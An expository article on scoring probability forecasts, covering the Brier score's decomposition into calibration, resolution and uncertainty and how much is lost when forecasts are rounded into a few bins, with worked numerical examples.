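# Calibration, sharpness and the cost of rounding probability forecasts to a few values

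## The Brier score and its parts: calibration, resolution and sharpness

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that a forecaster assigns to an event that will either happen or not, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 12% chance that a government falls before the summer. Many forecasters have to round to the nearest tenth or choose from a few phrases ranging from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". Replacing many forecast values with a few is called coarsening.

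*Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025), an introduction to scoring prediction tournaments, describes a forecaster who cannot reliably tell nearby probabilities apart. The forecaster sorts events into five bins, each 20 percentage points wide, and gives every event the midpoint of its bin, which is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Events that a more discerning forecaster might have put at 3%, 12% and 18% all get 10%.

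Rounding forecasts between 3% and 18% to 10% can do harm in two ways. The differences between the original forecasts may have carried information about which events would happen, and the five-value scale discards some of it. Separately, 10% may be a poor forecast for the group, for example if its events happen 5% of the time. The Brier score, the most widely used measure of the quality of probability forecasts, can be split by simple algebra into parts that correspond to these two problems.

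### The score

Let the outcome y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of N forecasts is the average squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome:

BS = (1/N) Σ (f − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain scores 0 if always right and 1 if always wrong, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

Published Brier scores come on two scales. When Brier (1950) introduced the measure at the US Weather Bureau, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, he added up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain". With only two outcomes those gaps are equal, so his scores are double what either gap alone would give, and run from 0 to 2. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, keep Brier's scale but note that it is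 now common to give half his quantity. MacKay halves the score and flips its sign, so that higher is better. A reader comparing a 0.19 from one source with a 0.12 from another has to check the scale first.

Brier illustrated his score with ten rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale (0.19 on Brier's). A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which would have scored 0.21. Saying 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

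What worried Brier was hedging. Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts, and a bad grading scheme tempts the forecaster to study the scheme instead of the weather. The squared error removes the temptation, at least in expectation. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports q. The score she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

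Multiplying out both sides confirms the identity. The forecaster's report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals her belief p and positive otherwise, so she expects the best score when she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a score proper if an honest report gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Kolassa notes in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that using the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, would reward extreme forecasts. Someone who believes 30% and says so expects an average absolute gap of 0.42, and can cut it to 0.30 by saying 0%.

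The same identity gives the expected loss from rounding a single forecast. If a forecaster believes 18% but must round to 10%, rounding adds 0.08², or 0.0064, to the expected Brier score. Only the distance matters, so moving from 3% to 10% adds as much as moving from 43% to 50%. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Under that rule, moving from 3% to 10% increases the expected loss nearly four times as much as moving from 43% to 50%. The harm from rounding at the ends of the scale therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

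A proper score encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster wants the best expected score, and in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) saw little reason to assume that forecasters do. A reward that jumps at a threshold, or goes only to the winner, removes the incentive to be honest. For example, MacKay's mathematics department at York runs forecasting tournaments on football championships. When he was leading the first one with a few games to go, he protected his lead by giving more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. A player in second place has the opposite incentive, to exaggerate in the hope of overtaking the leader.

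### Three properties of a set of forecasts

Calibration is the agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, from Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns 30% occur in the long run. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, usually grouped by probability. In 1920 the American forecaster Cleve Hallenbeck published a table, reproduced by Silva Filho and colleagues, of 123 rain forecasts grouped into ten-point bands. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49% band, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little low.

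Resolution measures how much the event rate varies from one forecast value to another. If it rains on 20% of the days with one forecast and on 60% of the days with another, the forecaster has separated drier days from wetter ones, even if the probabilities she gave don't match those rates. Resolution is the variance of these event rates.

Sharpness is how spread out the forecasts are. A forecaster who often uses 5% and 95% is sharper than one who always stays between 40% and 50%. For yes-or-no events, the variance of the forecasts is a convenient measure of sharpness, and it can be computed before any outcomes are known.

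### Taking the score apart

In a record of N forecasts, each distinct value fₖ appears nₖ times, and the event happened in a share rₖ of those cases. The base rate b is the share of all N cases in which the event happened.

Consider one group alone. In a share r of its cases the outcome is 1 and the squared error is (1 − f)². In the remaining 1 − r the squared error is f². The average for the group is

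r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

This is the identity from the honesty argument again, with the observed event rate standing where the forecaster's belief stood. Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share of the record:

BS = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − rₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) rₖ(1 − rₖ)

Frederick Sanders published this two-part form in 1963. The sum on the left is the reliability term, REL, which measures miscalibration and is zero when every forecast value matches its event rate. The sum on the right is the refinement term, which is zero only if, in each group, the event always happens or never happens.

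One more step gives the three-part form. Since rₖ(1 − rₖ) is rₖ − rₖ², the refinement term is the weighted average of the rₖ minus the weighted average of their squares. The average of the rₖ is b. The average of the squares is b² plus the variance of the rₖ, as it is for any set of numbers. So

refinement term = b(1 − b) − Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − b)²

The quantity b(1 − b) is the uncertainty term, UNC, and the variance being subtracted is resolution, RES. Put together:

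BS = REL − RES + UNC

Allan Murphy published this version in 1973. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* describes Murphy's derivation as long, with geometrical arguments and repeated solving of quadratic equations. This may be partly why the result is seen as harder than it is.

Only REL contains the forecast values fₖ, so if a forecaster with five bins relabels one from 10% to 15%, no other term changes. Resolution (RES) depends only on how the events are grouped. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, remarks that the forecaster influences this term, even though it is made entirely of outcomes, because the forecaster sorted the occasions into groups.

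The refinement term is also the lowest Brier score that any choice of labels can reach for a fixed set of bins, a result that Foster and Hart (2026) state in general form in *Proper Calibeating*. The labels that reach it are the event rates of the bins, and they are also the best labels under every other proper score. This matters for coarsening because the choice of bins limits how good a forecast's score can be, whatever the labels.

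UNC depends only on the events. It peaks at 0.25 when the base rate is one half and falls to zero when the event always or never happens, so comparing raw Brier scores across different sets of questions can mislead. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, one scoring 0.13 and the other 0.23. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, against 45% of her colleague's, so UNC was 0.09 for her and 0.2475 for him. She did 0.04 worse than if she had forecast the base rate for every patient, while he did 0.0175 better, despite his worse raw score. Subtracting UNC is a sensible first correction, though MacKay doubts that any correction makes scores from different tournaments fairly comparable.

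The three terms add up exactly to the Brier score only if all the forecasts in a group are the same number. Grouping forecasts of 3%, 12% and 18% together leaves a remainder. The event rates are also estimates from a finite record, and they can be misleading when a group has few cases.

### A hundred forecasts

Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts using two values only.

| Forecast | Times used | Events | Event rate | Sum of squared errors |
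|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 8 × 0.81 + 32 × 0.01 = 6.80 |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% | 36 × 0.09 + 24 × 0.49 = 15.00 |

The squared errors sum to 21.80, so the Brier score is 0.218. The decomposition has to give the same total. There were 44 events in 100, so

UNC = 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.2464

Both forecast values miss their event rates by ten points, so

REL = 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.0100

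The event rates lie 24 points below and 16 points above the base rate, so

RES = 0.4 × 0.24² + 0.6 × 0.16² = 0.0384

The three terms give 0.0100 − 0.0384 + 0.2464 = 0.2180, which is the Brier score. In the two-part form, the refinement term is 0.2464 − 0.0384 = 0.2080, and REL adds the other 0.0100.

Siegert's method finds the terms without calculating any variances, by scoring three sets of forecasts against the same outcomes. The forecasts as issued score 0.2180. Recalibrating them, which replaces 10% with 20% and 70% with 60%, lowers the score to 0.2080. Forecasting the base rate of 44% all hundred times scores 0.2464. REL is the amount by which recalibration lowers the score, 0.0100. RES is the difference between the base-rate score and the recalibrated score, 0.0384. UNC is the base-rate score. The method works for any score, not only Brier's.

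This forecaster is overconfident, since her forecasts are further from the base rate than the corresponding event rates are. But miscalibration accounts for little of her score. Most of the 0.218 arises because an event with a probability of 60% or 20% is still uncertain, and relabelling her forecasts can't change that.

Kolassa's example shows the same pattern on a scale with five allowed values (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%). With 64 forecasts and 30 events, the score is 0.199, with REL at 0.012, RES at 0.061 and UNC at 0.249. The calibration errors look large, since events forecast at 0% happened a quarter of the time, but correcting all of the errors would lower the score by only 0.012.

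### Same sorting, different numbers

The two groups of events stay the same (40 with an event rate of 20% and 60 with an event rate of 60%), and only the forecasts change. The last row of the table merges the groups.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Variance of forecasts | REL | RES | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 70% (as issued) | 0.0864 | 0.0100 | 0.0384 | 0.2180 |
| 20% and 60% (recalibrated) | 0.0384 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.2080 |
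| 0% and 100% | 0.2400 | 0.1120 | 0.0384 | 0.3200 |
| 70% and 10% (labels swapped) | 0.0864 | 0.2500 | 0.0384 | 0.4580 |
| 44% and 44% (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2464 |

The sharpness of the original forecasts is 0.0864, more than twice their resolution. The excess comes from overconfidence, since her forecasts for the two kinds of event were 60 percentage points apart and the observed frequencies were only 40 points apart. Moving the forecasts to 0% and 100% makes them much sharper still but adds nothing to resolution, and her score becomes worse than that of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

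Swapping the labels shows that calibration is separate from sharpness and resolution. The forecasts have the same spread as before and sort the events just as well, so sharpness and resolution have not changed, but the score is very poor. Yates gives the example of a stock analyst who assigns even multiples of ten per cent to every day on which the market will rise and odd multiples to every other day. Her resolution is perfect, so a client who has worked out the code knows in advance which days the market will rise, but a client who takes the numbers at face value will be misled.

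Only in the calibrated rows do sharpness and resolution agree, and the reason is immediate. If every forecast equals its event rate, the variance of the forecasts and the variance of the event rates are the variance of the same list of numbers. For a calibrated forecaster the whole score shrinks to

BS = UNC − variance of the forecasts

Yates has another decomposition that shows what happens away from that special case. It treats the score as the mean squared difference between two variables, the forecast and the outcome:

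BS = UNC + variance of forecasts + (average forecast − base rate)² − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

For the hundred forecasts, this gives 0.2464 + 0.0864 + 0.0004 − 2 × 0.0576, which is again 0.2180. The variance of the forecasts has a plus sign, so it worsens the score. It is offset only to the extent that the forecasts move with the outcomes, which the covariance measures. A forecaster who varies the forecasts from day to day for no good reason increases the variance but not the covariance, and so gets a worse score.

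The base-rate row shows why forecasters should not be judged by calibration alone. Forecasting 44% a hundred times is perfectly calibrated but, as DeGroot and Fienberg put it, "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the base rate. It also has a worse Brier score (0.2464) than the original forecaster (0.2180), even though she is miscalibrated. Knowing the base rate in advance does have some value, because by the identity a constant forecast of c scores UNC plus (c − b)². Yates observes that a banker would set c for loan defaults much better than a layperson. Brier wrote in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, since one must also know how often the forecaster uses the extreme classes.

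Real forecasters show calibration and resolution in different amounts. Yates reproduces the record of a Chicago weather forecaster whose predictions of rain twelve hours ahead came much closer to perfect calibration than to perfect resolution. In a recent experiment, training improved calibration more clearly than resolution. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) had 300 novices judge the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, before and after they practised with a classifier's predictions on view. Among those who saw the classifier's cautious probabilities, REL fell from about 0.063 to 0.041 on later images judged without help. Their resolution rose by 0.010, which was not credibly more than in the groups that saw other displays. They had mostly learned to make their probabilities less extreme, and there is less sign that their ability to tell the cells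 apart had improved more than the other groups' had.

### A tangle of names

The older papers use these words for different things, and one of the words is used for two quantities that move in opposite directions.

Sanders used "resolution" for the refinement term, which a good forecaster makes small. Ten years later Murphy used the same word for the variance of the event rates, which a good forecaster makes large. Yates distinguished them as "Sanders resolution" and "Murphy resolution". The two always add up to UNC, so they carry the same information, but a reader who confuses them will rank forecasters in reverse order. Silva Filho and colleagues trace two other terms in Sanders's account. "Validity" came from Miller (1962) and became "reliability", then "calibration loss". "Sharpness" came from Bross (1954), and Sanders used it for what is now called refinement loss. Tasche (2021), in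 *Calibrating sufficiently*, adds two terms from a textbook on classification, "inseparability" for refinement loss and "imprecision" for calibration loss.

| Writer | Word | What it refers to | For the 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders (1963) | resolution | refinement term | 0.2080, lower is better |
| Murphy (1973) | resolution | variance of event rates | 0.0384, higher is better |
| DeGroot and Fienberg | refinement | part of the score left once calibration is removed | −0.2080, higher is better |
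| Gneiting and colleagues | sharpness | concentration of the forecasts alone | 0.0864 as a variance, higher is better if calibrated |

DeGroot and Fienberg showed that every proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and they defined refinement independently of any score. If forecasters A and B are both well calibrated, A is at least as refined as B when someone with only A's forecasts could merge or randomise them to produce calibrated forecasts like B's. For example, the 20%-and-60% forecaster's forecasts can be turned into the 44% forecaster's by ignoring the difference between the groups, but the reverse is impossible because the 44% forecasts don't distinguish the groups. Among well-calibrated forecasters, the base-rate forecaster is the least refined, and one who says only 0% or 100% and is always right is the most refined.

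However, the ordering is partial. Many pairs of calibrated forecasters are not comparable, because each makes distinctions that the other misses. A score still ranks them, and different proper scores can rank them differently. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts in which one does at least as well as the other by the Brier score but worse by the spherical score, another proper rule. So a small difference in resolution between two calibrated forecasters should not carry much weight by itself. This problem does not arise when one forecaster is a coarsened version of the other, since the finer forecaster is at least as refined by construction.

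### Sharpness subject to calibration

The modern use of "sharpness" comes from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. They describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the events, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only. They advise forecasters to maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

They wrote about continuous quantities such as wind speed, where a forecast is a whole distribution and sharpness means narrow prediction intervals. A simulation shows why they wanted both calibration and sharpness. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a random number μ, then draws the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ. One forecaster knows μ, another knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes, and two more know μ but distort it in different ways. All four pass the usual calibration check almost perfectly,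 and their 90% intervals contain the outcome between 89.5% and 90.7% of the time. But those intervals have an average width of 3.29 units for the informed forecaster, 3.62 and 3.68 for the two who distort μ, and 4.65 for the long-run forecaster.

For continuous forecasts, the principle was a conjecture. The same paper gives examples in which a forecaster satisfies a weak form of calibration and is sharper than one who knows the true distribution, so whether the principle holds depends on how strict a form of calibration is required. For yes-or-no events, the principle follows from the formula for a calibrated forecaster's Brier score, UNC minus the variance of the forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters facing the same events, the one whose forecasts vary most has the lowest Brier score.

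The usual mistake is to drop the calibration condition. A miscalibrated forecaster can't judge her skill by the spread of her forecasts. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, replaces sharpness with resolution in the rule and extends it to forecasts of every type, including single-number ones. Under either version, the forecaster who said 10% and 70% should say 20% and 60% instead, which reduces her sharpness by more than half but leaves her resolution unchanged. She should then look for a way to distinguish the events within each group.

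## What merging forecasts into bins removes

On a coarse scale, a forecaster has to give one number to events that she can already tell apart.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 3%, 12% and 18% a hundred times each, and 3, 12 and 18 of the events happen. Her Brier score is 0.0941. If she must give all 300 events the same number, the best choice is their overall event rate, 11%, and her score worsens to 0.0979. The three event rates lie 8, 1 and 7 percentage points from 11%. The average squared distance, 0.0038, is the variance of the event rates and equals the increase in her score.

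### Why merging cannot raise resolution

Take two forecast values that cover shares w₁ and w₂ of a record and have event rates r₁ and r₂. If the forecaster merges them, resolution falls by

w₁w₂(r₁ − r₂)² / (w₁ + w₂)

This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if the two event rates are equal, meaning that the distinction between the two values carried no information about the events. For the forecaster of the hundred events, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.0384, which is all the resolution her forecasts had.

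The same holds for bins that contain any number of forecast values. Let a bin cover a share W of the record and have the event rate R, and let the values inside it have shares wₖ and event rates rₖ. With b as the base rate,

Σ wₖ(rₖ − b)² = W(R − b)² + Σ wₖ(rₖ − R)²

To see this, write rₖ − b as (rₖ − R) + (R − b) and expand the square. The cross term vanishes because the rₖ average to R. The left side is what these forecasts contributed to resolution before the merger, and W(R − b)² is what they contribute afterwards. Adding up over all the bins gives

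RES after merging = RES before merging − within-bin variance of the event rates

This is the law of total variance. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives resolution from the same law. Merging does not change UNC, so the refinement term rises by the amount that resolution falls.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use less algebra to prove that merging groups can't lower the refinement term. No single forecast fits a group's outcomes better than the group's own event rate, so replacing that rate with the merged group's shared rate can't improve the fit.

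In a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one, a forecaster who says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days scores 0. Another who says 50% every day scores 0.25. Both are calibrated, and merging the first forecaster's two bins gives the second forecaster's record. Merging bins can't raise the score by more than 0.25, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above that.

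In their less regular example climate, rain tends to last exactly two days. The chance of rain the next day is 90% after a dry day and then a wet one, but 10% after a dry day and then two wet ones. A forecaster who has noticed this pattern keeps the two situations in separate bins, each with an outcome variance of 0.09. If they were equally common and she merged them, the joint bin would have an event rate of 50% and a variance of 0.25, an increase of 0.16 on those days.

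A calibration check can't detect the loss, since the merged forecasts are still calibrated. Tasche calls the within-group variance of event probabilities "grouping loss", a name he takes from Kull and Flach (2014), and warns that people who calibrate a classifier easily overlook it. His version can't be computed from a record of forecasts alone, because it uses each event's probability given everything the forecaster could have observed, and so also counts differences between events that she never expressed in her forecasts.

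### Merging and the refinement ordering

The argument so far uses squared distances, but DeGroot and Fienberg's ordering of calibrated forecasters shows that merging calibrated forecasts cannot improve the expected score under any other proper scoring rule either.

Let ν_A(x) be the share of days on which forecaster A says x, and let h(y|x) be a rule that gives the probability of announcing y when A has said x. DeGroot and Fienberg count A as at least as refined as B if some rule h satisfies, for every y,

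Σₓ h(y|x) ν_A(x) = ν_B(y)

Σₓ h(y|x) x ν_A(x) = y ν_B(y)

The upper equation requires the rule to reproduce how often B uses each value, and the lower one requires the new forecasts to be calibrated. Merging is a simple deterministic rule in which h(y|x) is 1 if y is the average forecast in x's bin and 0 otherwise. A calibrated forecaster who merges values therefore moves down the ordering, unless each bin contains only one value that she uses.

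A is at least as refined as B if and only if, for every continuous convex function c, the average of c(forecast) is at least as large for A as for B. Choosing c(x) = x² gives the result about variances. Every strictly proper score has a corresponding convex function, so merging distinct values worsens a calibrated forecaster's average score under all of them. Economists call the same relation a "mean-preserving spread" and use it to compare risky prospects.

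The exact loss of resolution under any strictly proper score comes from Bröcker (2008), *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*. Resolution falls by the average divergence between the merged event rate and the original ones, where the divergence is how much worse the score is, on average, when the forecast is the merged rate instead of the original one. For the Brier score, the divergence is the squared difference, so its average is the variance of the original rates within the bin. For the logarithmic score, the loss depends on where the bin lies, as it did for rounding a single forecast. Merging equal numbers of calibrated 3%, 12% and 18% forecasts reduces resolution by 0.022 under the logarithmic score, while merging 43%, 52% and 58% forecasts reduces it by about 0.008. Under the Brier score, the reduction is 0.0038 in both cases.

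Bröcker's formula for resolution doesn't require calibrated forecasts, because it depends only on how often the event occurs after each forecast. Calibration does affect the total score, though. Bröcker points out that a miscalibrated forecaster may score worse than someone less informed, which is how rounding can sometimes help (see "When rounding improves the score").

Adding bins never lowers resolution if the new bins come from splitting the old ones, so ten equal bins always do at least as well as five. MacKay writes more generally that having more bins improves resolution, but this can fail when the larger set doesn't subdivide the smaller one, as with seven equal bins and five, or three and two. Neither scale in such a pair is always better. For example, suppose a calibrated forecaster says only 40% and 60%, equally often. Two bins that meet at 50% separate these values and preserve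 her full resolution of 0.01. Three equal bins put both values in the middle bin, which reduces her resolution to zero.

Restricting the permitted forecast values also changes which calibrated forecaster is the least refined. Someone limited to multiples of 10% can't announce a base rate of 44%. DeGroot and Fienberg show that the least refined calibrated forecaster then uses only the two neighbouring values, here 40% on six days out of ten and 50% on the other four. This takes a little skill, because the events she puts at 50% must happen more often than those she puts at 40%.

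### The cost of K equal bins

Calculating the loss requires an assumption about how the forecasts are distributed. The simplest is that a calibrated forecaster uses every value between 0 and 1 equally often. The base rate is then 50%, so UNC is 0.25.

For values spread evenly over an interval of width h, the variance is the average squared distance from the centre. Integrating t² from −h/2 to h/2 and dividing by h gives h²/12. The whole scale has a width of 1, so her resolution is 1/12, or 0.0833, and her Brier score is 0.25 − 0.0833 = 0.1667. If she sorts her forecasts into K equal bins, each has a width of 1/K. Because she is calibrated, the event rates inside a bin are spread exactly as the forecasts are, and the within-bin variance is

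cost = 1/(12K²)

| Bins (K) | Bin width | Cost | Brier score after merging | Share of resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 0.0208 | 0.1875 | 25% |
| 3 | 33 points | 0.0093 | 0.1759 | 11% |
| 5 | 20 points | 0.0033 | 0.1700 | 4% |
| 7 | 14 points | 0.0017 | 0.1684 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 points | 0.0008 | 0.1675 | 1% |

The table assumes that each bin's label is the average of the forecasts in it. Other labels increase the loss from rounding, which is the subject of the section "Which number should stand for a bin".

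The loss from binning is inversely proportional to the square of K, the number of bins, because the score squares distances. Doubling the number of bins halves the distance between a typical forecast and the centre of its bin, which quarters the squared distance. The first few bins therefore matter most. Going from one bin to two recovers three quarters of the resolution, while going from five to ten recovers only another three percentage points. With a hundred bins, the loss would be less than 0.00001.

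The share of resolution lost to binning depends heavily on where the forecasts lie. In this table, five bins lose only 4% of the resolution when forecasts are spread evenly over the whole scale. Suppose another calibrated forecaster works on rare events and spreads her forecasts evenly between 0 and 20%. With five equal bins, all her forecasts land in the lowest one. She loses 0.0033, the same amount as the first forecaster because the bins are equally wide, but that is all the resolution she had, so she loses 100% of it.

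The absolute loss varies less. For a calibrated forecaster, the event rates in a bin can't differ by more than the bin's width, and their variance is greatest when half of them are at each edge. With K bins, the loss is therefore at most 1/(4K²), which is three times the figure in the table. For five bins, this limit is 0.01. The loss is zero if the forecaster already uses only one value in each bin.

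The same arithmetic applies to unequal bins. If forecasts are evenly spread, a bin of width h holds a share h of them and loses an average of h²/12 on each, so it adds h³/12 to the total loss. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, describe a seasonal forecasting system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that issued its temperature probabilities in seven categories, with edges at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. With evenly spread forecasts, these categories would lose 0.0033, the same as five equal bins, and the wide top category would account for two thirds of that. The actual loss was probably smaller, because the probabilities were for terciles (the coldest, middle or warmest third of the historical range). Terciles have a base rate of one third, so forecasts above 0.7 should have been fairly rare.

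### Why the usual three terms stop adding up

Binning causes a separate problem for anyone analysing forecasts after the event. The identity BS = REL − RES + UNC groups forecasts that have the same value, but a statistical model may give nearly every event a different forecast. If all the forecasts differ, each group contains one event and has an event rate of 0 or 1, so RES equals UNC and REL equals the Brier score. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, call this case trivial. The identity still holds, but splitting the score this way gives no information about the forecaster.

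Analysts therefore sort the forecasts into bins and compute the three terms from each bin's average forecast and event rate. Stephenson and colleagues note that this practice had become so common that one published article said estimating reliability and resolution requires bins. But the three terms, computed this way, leave a remainder.

To find what is missing, consider one bin with average forecast F and event rate R. The average squared error in the bin equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The average error is F − R. The error is a difference between two variables, the forecast f and the outcome y, so its variance is the variance of y plus the variance of f minus twice their covariance. The variance of the outcomes is R(1 − R). Together,

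average squared error in the bin = (F − R)² + R(1 − R) + var(f) − 2 cov(f, y)

Averaged over the bins, weighted by their share of the forecasts, (F − R)² becomes REL and R(1 − R) becomes UNC − RES. The other two pieces are new:

BS = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV is the within-bin variance of the forecasts, and WBC is twice the within-bin covariance of forecasts and outcomes. Both are zero if every bin contains only one forecast value, and the decomposition then reduces to Murphy's identity.

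We can check this with the 300 forecasts of 3%, 12% and 18%. With all of them in one bin, the average forecast and the event rate are both 11%, so REL is zero. RES is also zero because there is only one bin. UNC is 0.0979, the variance of the forecasts is 0.0038, and WBC is 0.0076. The five terms give 0.0979 + 0.0038 − 0.0076 = 0.0941, the score of her original forecasts. The three usual terms give 0.0979, the score she would have got by forecasting 11% every time.

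Prati and Johari explain that, in general, the three terms computed on bins exactly decompose the score of a different set of forecasts, in which the bin's average replaces each original value. An analyst who reports them as a breakdown of the original score is evaluating those averaged forecasts instead of the original ones.

For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance of forecasts and outcomes within a bin equals the variance of the forecasts. WBC is then twice WBV, and the three-term sum is too high by exactly WBV, which matches the within-bin variance result. If the forecasts vary within a bin in a way unrelated to the outcomes, the covariance is zero and the three-term sum is too low. The sum therefore doesn't always overstate the score, which Stephenson and colleagues weren't sure about.

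The five-term formula also connects two decompositions from the previous section, and the number of bins determines where it falls between them. When each forecast value has its own bin, the formula reduces to Murphy's decomposition. When all forecasts share a single bin, RES is zero, REL is the squared gap between the average forecast and the base rate, and the formula becomes Yates's covariance decomposition.

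### Sea-surface temperatures in the Pacific

Stephenson and colleagues applied their formula to seasonal forecasts of the tropical Pacific from DEMETER, a European project that combined seven climate models. The forecasts gave the probability that the sea surface at a given place would be warmer than normal. For each place and date, they fitted a bell curve to the seven models' predictions and used the area under the curve above the normal temperature as the probability. The forecasts could therefore take any value between 0 and 1.

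They pooled 56 points along the equator and 88 start dates between 1980 and 2001, which made 4,928 events, of which 2,456 happened. With a base rate so close to one half, UNC was 0.25. The Brier score of the original, unbinned forecasts was 0.19, so the models had real skill. (Neighbouring stretches of ocean warm and cool together, so this is much less evidence than 4,928 independent events would be. The arithmetic of binning isn't affected.)

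They then computed the three usual terms with 1, 2, 5 and 10 equal bins. They report that with few bins, the sum exceeded the true score by up to 25%. With one bin the sum is essentially UNC, or 0.25, which is about 30% above the true score of 0.19, so they may have divided the gap by 0.25 instead. In the table's example of evenly spread forecasts, the excess is 50% with one bin, 12.5% with two and 2% with five.

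Resolution was zero with one bin and grew as the bins became narrower, as it must when each set of bins subdivides the previous one. REL grew too, because errors in opposite directions can cancel inside a wide bin. Suppose events forecast at 25% happen 15% of the time, and events forecast at 35% happen 45% of the time. If the two forecasts are equally common, a bin from 20% to 40% has an average forecast of 30% and an event rate of 30%, and looks perfectly calibrated. Wide bins therefore make a forecaster look better calibrated than she is, but they also understate her resolution. In the Pacific data, they understated resolution by more than they understated REL, so the three-term sum came out too high.

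The two within-bin terms shrank towards zero as the number of bins grew, but they were substantial compared with REL and RES when there were five or fewer bins. Stephenson and colleagues expected that the terms could remain substantial with more than five bins for less skilful systems with fewer forecasts.

### Generalised resolution

Five terms are awkward to report, and Stephenson and colleagues fold the new ones into resolution:

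GRES = RES − WBV + WBC

Replacing RES with this "generalised resolution" (GRES) restores the usual three-term form, BS = REL − GRES + UNC, which is exact for the original forecasts whatever bins are used. In the Pacific example, GRES changed much less with the number of bins than RES did. Even with a single bin, where RES is zero by definition, GRES was about 0.06, the difference between UNC and the Brier score.

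They add the terms to resolution rather than reliability because a forecaster can't easily remove them by relabelling her values one for one. The terms disappear only if she publishes the bin averages instead of her own numbers. Those averages score REL − RES + UNC, while her own numbers would have scored REL − GRES + UNC. The simplification therefore raises her Brier score by GRES − RES, which anyone who still has the original forecasts and the outcomes can compute.

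The name "generalised resolution" is slightly misleading, however, because GRES is reduced by whatever miscalibration the bins hide. The forecaster who said 10% and 70% has a resolution of 0.0384 and a REL of 0.0100. With both of her values in one bin, her average forecast is 46% against a base rate of 44%, so the binned REL is only 0.0004. The within-bin terms are 0.0864 and 0.1152, which makes GRES 0.0288. This is 0.0096 below her true resolution, the same amount by which binning lowered REL. Since the Brier score and UNC don't depend on the bins, GRES has to rise along with REL as the bins become narrower, as Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge.

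In the same example, if she merged her two values and forecast 46% every time, she would lose 0.0384 of resolution but also remove 0.0096 of miscalibration. Her Brier score would therefore rise by only 0.0288, from 0.2180 to 0.2468. For a forecaster with worse calibration or less resolution, merging can lower the Brier score.

Later work has mostly tried to avoid hand-picked bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe how the failure of Murphy's identity for continuous forecasts led to half a century of increasingly complex decompositions, including Stephenson's. Their alternative, CORP, uses an algorithm to choose the bins from the data, then finds the three terms by Siegert's method, so they always add up. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) says the two within-bin terms deal with the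 binning problem for the Brier score, but prefers CORP because it works for every proper score.

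## Which number should stand for a bin: midpoints, averages and bin edges

The losses calculated so far for equal bins apply when each label is the average of the forecasts in its bin. Many real scales use the midpoint instead, and a poor label adds a further loss.

Suppose the forecasts in one bin average R. If the forecaster is calibrated, R is also the bin's event rate. Replacing a forecast f with the label c raises her expected Brier score by (f − c)², just as in rounding a single forecast. Averaging over the bin and expanding the square around R, as in the proof about merging, gives

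average cost = variance of the forecasts in the bin + (c − R)²

The variance is the resolution lost by merging. It doesn't depend on the label c, so no choice of c can recover it. The squared gap is new miscalibration, and it disappears if the label equals the event rate.

### A bin from 0 to 20%

Suppose the bin holds 80 calibrated forecasts of 2% and 20 of 12%. In the long run, 4 in 100 of these events happen.

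| Label | Lost resolution | New miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original forecasts) | 0 | 0 | 0.0368 |
| 4% (bin average) | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0384 |
| 2% (commonest forecast) | 0.0016 | 0.0004 | 0.0388 |
| 10% (midpoint) | 0.0016 | 0.0036 | 0.0420 |

Using the midpoint raises the score by 0.0052. The forecaster could have avoided 0.0036 of this, or about 69%, by keeping the same bin and labelling it 4%.

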